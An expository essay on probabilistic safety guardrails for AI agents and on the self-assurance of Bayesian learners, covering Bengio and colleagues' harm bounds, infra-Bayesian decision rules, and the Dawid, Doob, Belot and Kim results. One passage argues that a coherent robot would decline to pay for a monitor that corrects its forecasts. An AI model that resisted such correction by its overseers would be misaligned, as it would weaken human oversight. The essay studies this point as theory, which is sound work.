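Some safety researchers want to use a machine's credences to block dangerous actions. In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes a robot in front of two doors, with two theories that fit its data equally well. On one theory, going left kills people and going right leads to cake. On the other, going left leads to cake and going right leads to nothing. If the robot picks a theory at random and acts on it, it will kill people with probability 1/4, but if it takes both theories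 into account, it will go right.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) asks whether such a machine can put an upper limit on the *true* probability of harm. The paper assumes that the machine starts with a countable list of theories and positive credence in the true one, and that each theory gives a probability of harm for every proposed action. The machine must also calculate its updated credences, and the paper leaves open how to do this in realistic cases.

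The first result concerns independent data from a fixed distribution. It defines the "cautious but plausible" theory as the one with the largest product of the machine's current credence in it and the probability of harm it gives. With probability 1 under the true distribution, after some point this theory never gives a lower probability of harm than the true theory does. This is because the true theory eventually has the highest credence, so any rival with a larger product must give a higher probability of harm. The result does not specify how much data this takes.

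The robot in the earlier example carries on because it has a credence of 0.8 that the chance of failure is 0.0125 and a credence of 0.2 that the chance is 0.2. Multiplying each credence by its chance gives 0.01 and 0.04. The cautious theory is the one with the larger product, which here is the theory that the chance of failure is 0.2, and a robot that relied on that theory would stop.

If the data are not independent, the machine's credence in the true theory may never approach 1. But Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its initial value. They use this result to set an upper limit on the probability of harm. The machine ranks its theories by credence and keeps each one whose credence is at least a fraction α of the combined credence of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's initial credence,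 then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability given by any theory in the set.

For the robot, a 95% guarantee requires α to be just below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. After 15 test runs without a failure, its credence that the chance is 0.2 is still about 0.0105, so it keeps this theory and its limit remains 0.2. After a 16th, the credence drops to 0.0085, the theory leaves the set, and the limit falls to 0.0125. If the chance really is 0.2, the probability of 16 runs without a failure is about 0.03, which is within the 5% that the guarantee allows.

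Bengio and colleagues tested these limits in a game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten features, each either 0 or 1, and its average reward depends on a hidden list of ten 0s and 1s. The agent starts with equal credence in all 1,024 possible lists, so the true list always has positive credence. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends. The actions with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. A guardrail estimates each action's probability of causing an explosion and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

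Over 10,000 games, the performance of the guardrail based on the set of theories depended heavily on α. When α was near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. The agent rarely died when α was near 0, but it earned little because the guardrail blocked almost everything. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like a simpler one that used the agent's average credence in an explosion, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With 1,024 equally credible lists, the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only if α is below about 0.00005, a range in which the guardrail blocks almost everything.

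Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution among their open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict that harmless actions will do harm. Learning what harm is presents another difficulty. The theory that harm has occurred and the theory that someone has *recorded* harm make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate. The data cannot separate them until the recording fails, and then they fit the wrong theory better.

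### Later guardrails

In 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and estimate risks without pursuing goals of its own. Its guardrail would average the probability of harm over all plausible explanations of the data. This avoids relying on a single explanation, but the true probability can be higher than the average. For the robot that made the test runs, the average starts at 0.05, although the true chance may be 0.2.

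In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a different kind of guarantee for the same design. They consider a neural network trained to approximate the credences that an ideal Bayesian would have after seeing the training data. They limit the probability that training produces a dangerous network, meaning one whose errors would let serious harm past the guardrail. The limit is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialized ones with the same training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If the share were one in a million and training could multiply it by ten, the probability would be at most one in 100,000. They argue that both numbers should be small because harm of this kind needs many coordinated errors, and because the training never rewards the network for the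 effects of its answers.

The guarantee is relative to the ideal Bayesian's credences, not to the true distribution. More computation can bring the network closer to those credences, but they may be wrong if there is too little data or the hypothesis class is misspecified. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the ideal credences reflect the relevant hazards.

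In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) address excessive caution by giving the agent mentors, which can be people or trusted AI systems. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it also considers a very low reward, −L, possible. Long experience of good rewards makes it reluctant to try anything unfamiliar that might lead to −L. Whenever the best expected value it can find is −1 or lower, it hands control to a mentor. For example, if L is 99 and the agent's best plan has a 98% chance of the maximum reward and a 2% chance of receiving −99 forever, the expected value is −1, so the agent defers.

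The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less often as it learns. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will do about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that it will not be the first to cause any sufficiently simple kind of event that the mentors have avoided. These results again assume that the agent starts with positive credence in the true environment.

### Sets of distributions

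Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 to avoid that assumption. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions, called a *credal set*, instead of a single distribution. The hypothesis is correct if the true distribution is anywhere in the set. A machine can therefore have a correct hypothesis about part of the world, for instance that it never rains on a Sunday, and leave the rest open.

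To choose an action, the machine calculates its expected utility under each distribution in the set C and takes the lowest result. It then picks the action for which this is highest:

choose a to maximize min_{p ∈ C} EU_p(a).

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this rule, like ordinary expected utility, follows from natural axioms about preferences.

Suppose the machine with the coin replaces its two hypotheses with the set of all chances from 0.2 to 0.6, which includes the true chance, 0.4. If someone offers to sell it a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar on heads, the worst case is a chance of 0.2 and an average loss of 30 cents. The machine therefore declines, and avoids the average loss of 10 cents that the misspecified Bayesian accepted. It would also refuse to sell the ticket at that price, because the chance might be 0.6. It buys below 20 cents,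 sells above 60 cents, and otherwise does nothing.

In a more elaborate example from Gelb, there are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega, a very good predictor, asks one of the questions. The player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong, or decline. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance on either question, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega predicts his answers and asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way Omega might choose the question. Every bet has a negative expected value in the worst case, so she declines.

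Gelb calls this a Dutch book, but Bob loses only on average and will sometimes win. He could also avoid the loss while remaining a Bayesian, by giving enough credence to the hypothesis that Omega predicts his answers. He loses because he leaves that hypothesis out. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't need to know how Omega chooses.

One objection to this rule is that it is over-cautious. If the inspection robot's set contains every chance of failure from 0 to 0.3, carrying on costs an average of 30 in the worst case, so the robot stops every time for an inspection that costs 10. If the chance is actually 0.02, carrying on would cost only 2 on average. A larger set is more likely to contain the true chance, but its worst case is also worse. With a set from 0 to 1, the robot would stop for any inspection costing less than 100. The rule also ignores that some chances in the set may be much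 more plausible than others.

In the infra-Bayesian approach, the machine can consider many credal sets and learn which of them describes the world, instead of acting on one large set forever. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) studies a machine that chooses repeatedly among actions, each with its own fixed but unknown credal set. For certain classes of hypotheses, Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves an upper limit on its *regret*, the amount by which it falls short of what a machine that already knew the sets could guarantee itself in the worst case.

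For the robot, a strong hypothesis might be that the chance of failure is never above 0.05, and a weaker one that it is never above 0.3. If the stronger hypothesis is true, the data can't refute the weaker one, because a chance that is never above 0.05 is also never above 0.3. The robot can start by acting on the stronger hypothesis and give it up if failures become too frequent. Until then, it does not pay 10 for an inspection, because carrying on would cost at most 5 on average if the stronger hypothesis were true.

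This answers only part of the objection. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* uses the same standard and notes that it is easier to meet than one based on the best choice in hindsight. Suppose the price of inspection falls to 3 and the chance of failure is really 0.01. A robot that has learned only that the chance is at most 0.05 will pay 3 per run to avoid an average loss of 1. It has no regret by Kosoy's standard, because it could not guarantee a smaller loss given its hypothesis. To do better, it needs a narrower hypothesis that is still true.

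## Self-assurance: a Bayesian machine's certainty of its own success

A robot's credences do not show whether its hypotheses include a true one. Even so, an ordinary Bayesian robot is certain that its forecasts will be calibrated in the long run and that it will find the answer to any question that a complete record of the data would settle. A machine is *self-assured* if it gives credence 1 to its own success in this way.

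### Dawid's theorem

Suppose a robot forecasts each day whether its joint will fail on the next, and always learns the outcome. An engineer tests it on a selection of days. She may choose them by any rule she likes, such as hot days, days after a failure, or days with a forecast near 0.2, as long as she decides whether to include a day before she sees its outcome. After n selected days, let p be the share that brought a failure and q̄ the average forecast. The theorem that Dawid published in 1982 says that

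Π(p − q̄ approaches 0, if the selected days never run out) = 1.

The theorem implies that if the engineer selects the days with forecasts close to 0.2, the robot is certain that about 20% of those days will have a failure. Likewise, a robot that gives a 75% interval for each day's temperature is certain that, in the long run, 75% of its intervals will contain the temperature.

The engineer must not see the outcomes before she selects the days, because she could then select only days without failures and make p equal to 0. The robot must also learn the outcomes as it goes. In the earlier example of 100 joints with a 0.2 chance that all are defective, a robot that has to make all its forecasts in advance will assign every joint a 0.2 chance of failure, although it is certain that the share of failures will be 0 or 1. If it sees the first joint tested, it can correctly forecast 0 or 1 for the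 rest.

### The proof

Let eₙ be the outcome on the nth selected day (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) minus the forecast q. The robot gives credence q to an error of 1 − q and credence 1 − q to an error of −q, so its expected error is 0, whatever has happened before. Besides this, the proof uses only the countable additivity of Π.

1. Give each error less weight than the one before, and keep a running total Uₙ = e₁ + e₂/2 + … + eₙ/n. Since the robot expects each new term to average 0, it always expects the total to stay where it is. A process with this property is a *martingale*, and a gambler's winnings from fair bets are the standard example.
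2. The average of eₙ² is q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4. The products of different errors average 0, because the later error averages 0 given the earlier one. The average of Uₙ² is therefore at most ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is about 0.41 however large n becomes.
3. By the martingale convergence theorem, a martingale with a limit of this kind on its average square settles down to some finite value with probability 1. If it kept swinging between two levels, a gambler could buy at the lower level and sell at the higher one, again and again, and make an unlimited profit from fair bets.
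4. If Uₙ settles down, the plain average (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n must approach 0, a fact known as Kronecker's lemma. For example, if every error were 0.1, Uₙ would be 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. The plain average is p − q̄, so this completes the proof.

Coherent forecasters with absurd opinions are self-assured too. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane mentions someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day.

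Any coherent robot is also almost certain of success over a finite record. A standard inequality for martingales implies that it starts with a credence of less than five in a billion that p and q̄ will differ by more than 0.1 over its first 1,000 selected days.

### Self-assured and truly guaranteed

The theorem concerns Π(calibrated), the robot's own credence that it will be calibrated. Success is *truly guaranteed* only if the true probability, P(calibrated), is 1, and Π(calibrated) can be 1 even when P(calibrated) is not. Suppose a robot treats its runs as independent, with a 0.05 chance of failure each time, when the chance is really 0.2. It assigns probability 1 to the share of failures approaching 0.05, but the true probability of that is 0. The misspecified coin learner, which ends up forecasting 0.6 for a coin with a 0.4 chance of heads, also assigned probability 1 to being calibrated.

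Miscalibration can be harder to see when the forecasts are calibrated overall. Dawid considers a forecaster who uses Laplace's rule when each outcome depends on the one before. Suppose the chance of a failure is 0.8 on the day after a failure and 0.05 on other days, so that failures occur on one day in five in the long run. The robot's forecasts approach 0.2, so it is calibrated over all days. But its forecasts for days after a failure are also close to 0.2, and failures occur on 80% of those days. The rule that selects these days doesn't look ahead, so calibration on them has credence 1 under Π, but it has probability 0 under P. The robot stops every day and loses 10 each time. If it knew the pattern, it would stop only on days after a failure and lose 6 a day on average.

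A robot with a grain of truth is guaranteed to be calibrated on the days the engineer selects. Its Π gives positive credence to everything that has positive probability under P. By Dawid's theorem, Π gives credence 0 to miscalibration on those days, so the true probability of miscalibration must also be 0. The robot's certainty is not evidence that it has a grain of truth, because a robot without one is equally certain.

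### Why Dawid thought the theorem destructive

Dawid saw the theorem as a problem for Bayesians. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, and he thought no realistic forecaster would be very confident of his own calibration, yet coherence requires him to be completely confident of it.

This conflicts with Cromwell's rule, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to think it possible that they were mistaken. In its simple form, the rule forbids giving credence 0 to anything possible. That is too strict when there are uncountably many possibilities, since a dart has to land somewhere and an agent cannot give positive credence to every exact point. Dawid therefore allowed a credence of 0 for events we can safely ignore, such as the dart's hitting a point specified in advance, but miscalibration is not such an event. He found the revised rule compelling,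 and said the theorem had shaken his confidence that coherence applies universally.

A coherent robot cannot correct its forecasts to match the record, because Π already accounts for the record. Under Π, failures on the days when the robot forecasts 0.2 are distributed like independent tosses of a coin with a 0.2 chance, however many failures have already happened. J. Michael Harrison had earlier described a "potentially miscalibrated" person, who is unsure whether his future probabilities will match the frequencies. Dawid's theorem implies that no coherent forecaster who learns each outcome can have this doubt.

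Dawid thought the problem harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users treat it as provisional and replace it when its predictions go wrong. He concluded that people should treat their own Π the same way, even though this is incoherent. He also admitted that nothing guarantees the incoherent procedure will do better.

His solution for machines relies on someone other than the machine. Suppose an engineer offers to install a monitor that changes the robot's forecasts when they don't match the record. The robot's present forecasts already lead to the best expected outcomes according to its own credences, so it expects the monitor to make its decisions worse or leave them as they are. It would therefore not pay for a monitor, even if it badly needed one.

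Kadane was less troubled by the theorem, which he took to mean that he expects eventually to learn everything there is to learn about tomorrow's rain. He also thought no person could have a Π of the kind it requires, since she would have to list every discovery that might affect her forecasts and decide in advance how to respond. A machine's program can do this for every record it might receive, so this second point is less reassuring to an engineer.

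### Certainty of reaching the truth

Joseph Doob's theorem of 1953, a version of which Paul Lévy had published in 1937, is the corresponding result about convergence. Let H be any hypothesis whose truth depends only on the complete record, such as "failures will eventually stop". Then

Π(the credence in H approaches 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false) = 1.

The robot's successive credences in H also form a martingale, because a coherent robot's expected credence tomorrow equals its credence today. These credences stay between 0 and 1, so the robot is certain that they will converge. Since the complete record determines whether H is true, the robot is also certain that they will converge to 1 if H is true and to 0 if it is false.

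This certainty is also compatible with failure. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent with exchangeable credences, who gives credence 1 from the start to the claim that the share of heads in a sequence has a limit. If the coin produces Gelb's sequence of ever-longer runs, the share has no limit, but the agent remains certain that it has one. The paper calls a sequence *deceptive* if it leads the agent towards certainty of a falsehood. The agent cannot distinguish this from becoming certain of a truth.

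### Belot's charge of immodesty

In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that these theorems are a liability for Bayesianism as an account of rationality. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) His argument has five steps.

1. Some questions can never be settled by a finite record. One is whether the record is *periodic*, meaning that it repeats the same block forever. Any finite record could be the start of a periodic sequence or of one that isn't.
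2. It is reasonable to stay *open-minded* about such a question. However long the record, some continuations should raise the machine's credence in periodicity to 1/2 or more, and others should bring it below 1/2.
3. An open-minded machine fails on topologically typical sequences. In the game from the calibration results, where two players take turns adding days to the record, the player who wants the machine to fail can repeat a pattern until its credence reaches 1/2, then break the pattern until its credence drops again. If she does this on every turn, the machine changes its mind forever.
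4. By Doob's theorem, the machine gives credence 0 to the set of all sequences on which it fails.
5. Someone who knows that failure is typical can reasonably think that she might fail. Bayesianism forbids her to think so.

The engineer cannot remove the problem by adjusting the machine's credences, because fixing its failures on one set of sequences leaves it failing on others. Belot proves that every choice of credences fails on infinitely many sequences, and that every finite record is the start of at least one of them.

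A Bayesian could reject step 2 and forbid open-mindedness. Belot replies with the example of a physical system whose motion is probably chaotic but might be periodic, such as Saturn's moon Hyperion. It seems strange that rationality should require an observer to let some finite record settle the question, whatever she sees later.

Belot's result about calibration doesn't need step 2, because *every* forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences. Schervish had shown that there are uncountably many sequences on which all computable forecasters are miscalibrated. Dawid replied that these sequences must be rare in some sense, since every computable Bayesian assigns credence 0 to the whole set of them, but Belot proves that they are topologically typical. Dawid's reply also relies on the forecasters' confidence in themselves, which is what the dispute is about.

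Belot objects partly that the machine's confidence doesn't reflect how hard its task is. David Freedman proved in 1963 that a Bayesian who gives some credence to every range of biases will find a coin's bias with true probability 1. But for a process with infinitely many possible outcomes, like a die with endless faces, typical Bayesian learners fail for typical values of the chances, even though some learners with well-chosen credences always succeed. A learner facing the die is still as certain of success as one facing the coin.

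### Is topological size a reason for doubt?

Simon Huttegger objects that topology is a theory of closeness and probability is a theory of rational belief, so we have no reason to expect a principle connecting them in the way Belot needs. A fair coin supports his objection, because the share of heads approaches 1/2 with true probability 1, yet the set of sequences where this happens is topologically negligible. In a topologically typical sequence, the share of heads keeps returning to values close to 0 and close to 1. An engineer who based her expectations on typicality would have to predict that her robot's failure rate will swing forever between almost 0% and almost 100%. Step 5 is therefore weak, because the typical sequences on which a machine fails can have a true probability of 0.

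Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, leaves this dispute open and asks how often the conflict arises. That depends on how complicated the question is. The table applies her classification to the robot, assuming it gives some credence to every finite record.

| Question | What can settle it | Where the robot reaches the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a failure in the first 100 runs? | a finite record, either way | on every sequence |
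| Will there ever be a failure? | a finite record, if the answer is yes | on every sequence except perhaps the one with no failures |
| Will failures eventually stop? | no finite record | not on typical sequences, if the robot is open-minded |

Quantities that the data determine more and more precisely, such as a temperature whose digits arrive one at a time, belong in the same class as the first question. For a broader class that includes the second question, Zaffora Blando proves that the agent is certain of success and that success is topologically typical. But at every higher level of complexity, any computable agent of this kind faces some question on which success is topologically negligible. One such question is whether the data pass every computable test of randomness appropriate to the agent's distribution. The agent is certain that they will, but typical sequences fail at least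 one test.

Belot (2023), in *Edenic Orgulity*, gives a version of the charge in which topology plays only a minor role. A gardener tosses a fair coin to choose between a coin whose bias is a rational number (a fraction) and one whose bias is irrational, then tosses the chosen coin forever. He offers two games, each with a small prize for guesses that converge on the truth and a very unpleasant penalty for guesses that don't. In the first game, the player guesses the long-run share of heads. If she always guesses the share so far, she has no chance of losing, whatever the bias. In the second, she guesses whether the bias is rational, and no strategy is safe for every bias. Some strategies risk losing for every rational bias within some range, and the rest have no chance of winning for uncountably many irrational biases.

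It seems reasonable to play the first game and decline the second. But a Bayesian is certain of winning both, so she plays both. Belot thinks she can't see that the second is harder because expected utility treats her known chances and her own guesses alike. Agents that choose by the worst case, such as infra-Bayesian ones, can decline the second game because they don't have to pick a single distribution over the possible biases.

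Both periodicity and the gardener's second game concern infinite sequences, which no machine will ever observe. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that Belot's concerns largely disappear if we think of convergence as learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. This is a good reply to the puzzles about infinity, but it doesn't help with Dawid's problem. The robot that treats its 0.2 chance of failure as 0.05 is almost certain that its next 1,000 forecasts will be close to the frequencies, even though they almost certainly won't be.

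### Credences that leave room for failure

Other replies change the Bayesian account so that an agent can doubt its own success. Adam Elga, in a 2016 reply to Belot, points out that both theorems need countable additivity, which de Finetti and Savage did not require.

A robot might think the chance of a failure is now 0.02. It gives credence 1/2 to the chance jumping to 0.2 on some future day and staying there, but credence 0 to the jump happening on any particular day. Countable additivity would rule this out, because the credences for the separate days would have to add up to 1/2. Without that requirement, the robot is coherent. It will forecast 0.02 every day, because it is always sure that the jump has not happened yet. It is also modest, because it gives credence 1/2 to these forecasts being miscalibrated in the long run.

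This doubt is useless to the engineer. If the jump happens and the robot sees 200 failures in 1,000 days, it will still be sure that the jump is yet to come. It will go on forecasting 0.02 and never stop for inspection. Its doubt concerns only the infinite future, so it doesn't affect any bet that ends on a particular day.

Gong and colleagues make a related objection to Elga's own example, in which the agent is certain to become convinced of a falsehood. The agent may admit in advance that this could happen, but once the data have made the agent certain, it acts exactly like an immodest agent. They conclude that giving some credence to failure is not enough to make an agent modest.

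Brian Weatherson argues for imprecise credences, in which a set of distributions replaces the single Π. Suppose one distribution in the set gives every run a 0.05 chance of failure and another gives every run a 0.2 chance. Each assigns probability 1 to its own forecasts being calibrated and probability 0 to the other's being calibrated. A robot with this set is therefore not certain that a forecast of 0.05 will be calibrated. Unlike the finitely additive robot's doubt, this doubt can affect what the robot does today. If it chooses by the worst case, it will stop for inspection. But the set must still include a distribution close to the truth, and the robot may be wrongly certain that it does.

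### Doubts about one's own credences

A Bayesian robot that can read its own memory knows what its present credence is, so it cannot express self-doubt by having credences about its credences. It is more useful to ask whether its present credence is the right one.

In the 1980s, Haim Gaifman developed a theory of higher-order probability for this purpose. It adds statements such as "the right probability of a failure is 0.2", where the right probability could be the chance or an expert's opinion. Its main condition, the counterpart of the Principal Principle for such statements, is that the agent's credence must equal the expected value of the right probability.

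The robot can therefore know that its forecast is not the chance, as it does when it forecasts 0.05 knowing that the chance is either 0.0125 or 0.2. But it can't think that its forecast is too low on average, because it would then have to raise the forecast until it no longer thought so.

Suppose the robot's main model puts the chance of failure at 0.05 on every run, and the robot gives credence 0.1 to the model being broken. The robot must also assign a chance of failure for that case. If it assigns 0.5, its forecast becomes 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095. The doubt raises the forecast, but the robot is still certain that its new forecasts, updated as the data come in, will be calibrated.

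Whether this helps depends on what the robot assumes if its model is broken. Suppose two robots both start with a credence of 0.095 that a run will fail, when the real chance is 0.2. If the model is broken, the first robot puts the chance of failure at exactly 0.5. The second treats the chance as unknown and spreads its credence evenly from 0 to 1, as Laplace's rule does. Suppose that 20 of the first 100 runs fail.

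| If the model is broken, the chance of a failure is | Credence that the model is broken, after 100 runs | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0006 | 0.050 |
| unknown, from 0 to 1 | 0.9999 | 0.206 |

The data fit 0.05 better than 0.5, so the first robot loses its doubt about a model that is wrong. The second robot discards the model, and its forecasts approach 0.2. But it would still miss a pattern in the order of the failures, because neither its model nor its alternative allows for one.

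## Correct and self-assured: Kim's theorem on learning the true probabilities

A coherent machine is certain of its own success whether its hypotheses are right or wrong, so this certainty alone is not an achievement. Kim asks when a machine can be both certain of success and right, and concludes that it can learn a true probability if and only if it can observe that probability directly, roughly by counting a whole population. No published reply to the paper seems to exist, so the objections below come from checking its definitions and proofs.

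### What counts as learning

Kim treats learning as a way of gaining knowledge, and a lucky guess is not knowledge. A machine learns a function when it succeeds in computing that function after processing as much data as it needs, even an infinite amount. To succeed, it must be right most of the time and be assured that it is. In the proofs, "most of the time" means *all but finitely often*. A machine can still succeed if it gets a probability wrong a thousand times and is right ever after, but not if it alternates forever between right and wrong.

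There is also a necessary condition. If a machine has learned the true probability of an event, then its credence equals that probability:

Π(Aₜ₊₁ | hₜ) = P(Aₜ₊₁ | hₜ).

The equality is exact, so a credence of 0.3999 does not satisfy it when the chance is 0.4. The condition is not sufficient, because a machine could satisfy it by luck. Kim's machine has unlimited time and memory, so real machines cannot learn anything that it cannot.

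Kim assumes that P is conditional on all the true facts so far, that nobody has to know those facts, and that the circumstances that give an event its probability keep recurring. Kim's example of recurrence is lung cancer caused by smoking. A smoker named Mary will die one day, but there will be other smokers. Recurrence gives the machine infinitely many opportunities to be right about the same probability. With only finitely many, it could be wrong every time and still count as right "all but finitely often".

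All this holds only if there are true probabilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) concludes that "there are no true probabilities to uncover", at least outside casino games.

### From learning to calibration

Theorem 4.6 says that if a machine learns a true probability as α, its forecasts of α are truly guaranteed to be calibrated.

The proof reuses Dawid's martingale argument with P in place of Π. On the days when the machine forecasts α, the share of events that occur approaches the average true probability on those days. If the machine is wrong on only finitely many of those days, that average approaches α. The argument is sound and does not require the days to be independent.

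Kim then uses the theorem in reverse to conclude that a machine has not learned if its calibration is not truly guaranteed. Kim spends the rest of the paper looking for the conditions under which the guarantee fails.

### The game against Nature

Kim describes forecasting as a game in which, each day, Nature chooses the true probability and the machine chooses a forecast. The machine wins if the two are equal; otherwise Nature wins. Nature is *perverse* with a forecast α if the true probability differs from α on infinitely many of the days when the machine forecasts α.

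Whether the machine's forecast matches the true probability depends on the order of play. Nature can always avoid a match if it sees the forecast first, and the machine can always produce one if it sees the true probability first. If they move at the same time, Kim argues, the probability of a match lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Nature is *uniformly perverse* if every forecast has a positive true probability of being wrong infinitely often. It is *selectively perverse* if at least one forecast, α₀, has zero probability of this, so that there is a *stopping time* after which α₀ is never wrong again. An ordinary coin with a 0.4 chance of heads is selectively perverse, because 0.4 is always right and every other forecast is always wrong.

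The paper ends with a list of cases, which comes to this:

| Nature | Is the machine assured that a stopping time arrives? | Does one arrive? | Can the machine learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly perverse | – | – | no |
| Selectively perverse | no | – | no |
| Selectively perverse | yes | no | no |
| Selectively perverse | yes | yes | yes |

(The third row describes a machine that is wrongly certain about a forecast that is not safe.)

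Theorem 4.36 equates the last row with direct observation. A machine *directly observes* a true probability if it has access in principle to a population and calculates the share with some attribute, and that share is the true probability. Kim also draws the practical lesson that a learner needs some kind of identical distribution but doesn't need independent data.

### A theorem that contradicts Dawid's

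The paper states two contradictory theorems before the game begins. Theorem 4.1 is Dawid's result that a coherent machine gives credence 1 to its own calibration. Theorem 4.8 states that no distribution over an infinite sequence of events can do this.

Kim bases Theorem 4.8 on Oakes. But Oakes denied only that a distribution could be calibrated on every sequence, and he restated Dawid's theorem without disputing it. A machine can be certain of its calibration even though it would be miscalibrated on some sequences, because it gives the set of those sequences a credence of 0.

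Kim argues that a machine able to imagine Oakes's Nature cannot rule it out, and so cannot be certain of being calibrated. But a coherent machine cannot give positive credence to any hypothesis on which it would be miscalibrated. By Dawid's theorem, its credence in being miscalibrated is 0, whereas giving such a hypothesis a credence of w would make that credence at least w times the probability of miscalibration on the hypothesis.

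It helps to see what goes wrong when a machine tries. Suppose it gives credence 0.99 to a constant 0.2 chance of rain and 0.01 to Oakes's rule, on which a forecast of x makes the chance of rain x + 1/2 (for x up to 1/2). Its forecast must average the two, so

x = 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × (x + 1/2),

which gives about 0.205. Each wet day raises its credence in Oakes's rule, and after four in a row that credence is about 0.70. At this point the machine has no coherent forecast left. The same equation now gives 1.35, which is not a probability. The other half of Oakes's rule, for forecasts above 1/2, gives 0.45, which is not above 1/2.

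Kim also says that Dawid's martingale property fails when P differs from Π. It would fail if Dawid had taken his averages under P, but he took them under Π because his theorem is about what the forecaster expects.

So Theorem 4.8 is false as stated. A weaker version is true, namely that a machine made incoherent by taking Oakes's Nature seriously might not be certain of its calibration. Dropping the theorem helps the rest of the paper, because Kim's last row requires a machine that is certain of its own success, which the theorem would make impossible.

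### Does Nature want to win?

Theorem 4.17 has a more serious problem. It says that if calibration at α is truly guaranteed, then Nature is not perverse with α. The robot without a thermometer, which always forecasts 0.2, is a counterexample. Its forecasts are calibrated with true probability 1, yet they are wrong every day, because the chance of a failure is 0.02 on cool days and 0.38 on hot ones.

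Kim acknowledges that Nature's departures from the forecast might average out in this way, but argues that Nature would then lose the game in the long run and so "has no reason to behave in this way". This step requires Nature to have a motive, but Kim says elsewhere that Nature is only a metaphor for whatever produces the data, and something like the weather has no motives.

An engineer might still want to assume an opponent, for example if someone is trying to fool her robot. The result would then apply to forecasting against that opponent, but Kim presents it as a limit on learning in general.

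Kim uses Theorem 4.17 to show that "most of the time" has to mean "all but finitely often". With the theorem lost, that reading is a stipulation. It may be a reasonable one, since few people would say that the robot without a thermometer has learned the chance of failure. But then a machine that is wrong infinitely often fails to learn because of how Kim defines learning, not because of calibration.

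The order of play causes a similar difficulty. The coin's chance does not depend on the machine's forecast, and the machine forecasts without knowing the chance, so Kim would count this as a simultaneous game in which a match is neither certain nor impossible. But if the chance is 0.4 on every toss, a forecast of 0.4 is certain to match it and a forecast of 0.3 is certain not to, because the chance is fixed even though the machine does not know it.

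There is also a gap in the proof that Nature is uniformly perverse when the machine cannot observe its moves. Kim argues that if a mismatch has a positive probability on infinitely many days, there is a positive probability of infinitely many mismatches. This does not follow. If the probability of a mismatch is 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, the expected total number of mismatches is 1, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many.

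### A coin with two possible chances

A case where a machine does learn shows the gap most clearly. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.4, and the machine starts with a credence of 1/2 that the chance is 0.2 and 1/2 that it is 0.4. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 0.4, and each tail multiplies them by 3/4.

The machine's first forecast is 0.3. After ten tosses with four heads it is about 0.35, and after 100 tosses with 40 heads it is about 0.399994. It approaches 0.4 but never equals it, because no finite record reduces the credence in 0.2 to 0. By Kim's necessary condition the machine never learns. (An ordinary computer would store the forecast as the same number as 0.4 after about 350 typical tosses, so it would pass because of rounding.)

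If the machine announces the more likely of the two chances instead of averaging them, it announces 0.4 whenever more than about 29.3% of the tosses so far have landed heads.

| Tosses | Probability that the announcement is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | about one in a trillion |

These probabilities shrink so fast that, with true probability 1, the machine makes only finitely many mistakes, and its announcement is exactly right from some toss on. But it cannot tell when that toss has come. After 40 heads in 100 tosses, 37 tails in a row would make it announce 0.2 again. This could happen even if the chance is 0.4, though with a probability of only about six in a billion.

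Does this machine meet Kim's standard? It is right all but finitely often, and it was certain from the start that it would be. An engineer could also use the announcements as the machine's credences. Multiplying them together gives a coherent distribution Π, which assigns probability 1 to its forecasts settling on 0.2 or 0.4 and to the long-run share of heads matching that value. From some toss on, Π's forecasts exactly equal P's.

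Kim, however, says that a learner cannot *tolerate error* infinitely often. A machine tolerates error on a day when it gives a probability of α but has some credence that the true probability is not α. The machine that announces the likelier chance does this forever. Kim's proof that this is impossible repeats the faulty step about infinitely many mismatches, with the machine's credences in place of the true probabilities. The step fails in the coin example because the machine's credence that its present announcement is wrong, though it never reaches 0, shrinks fast enough for the machine to be certain that its mistakes will end.

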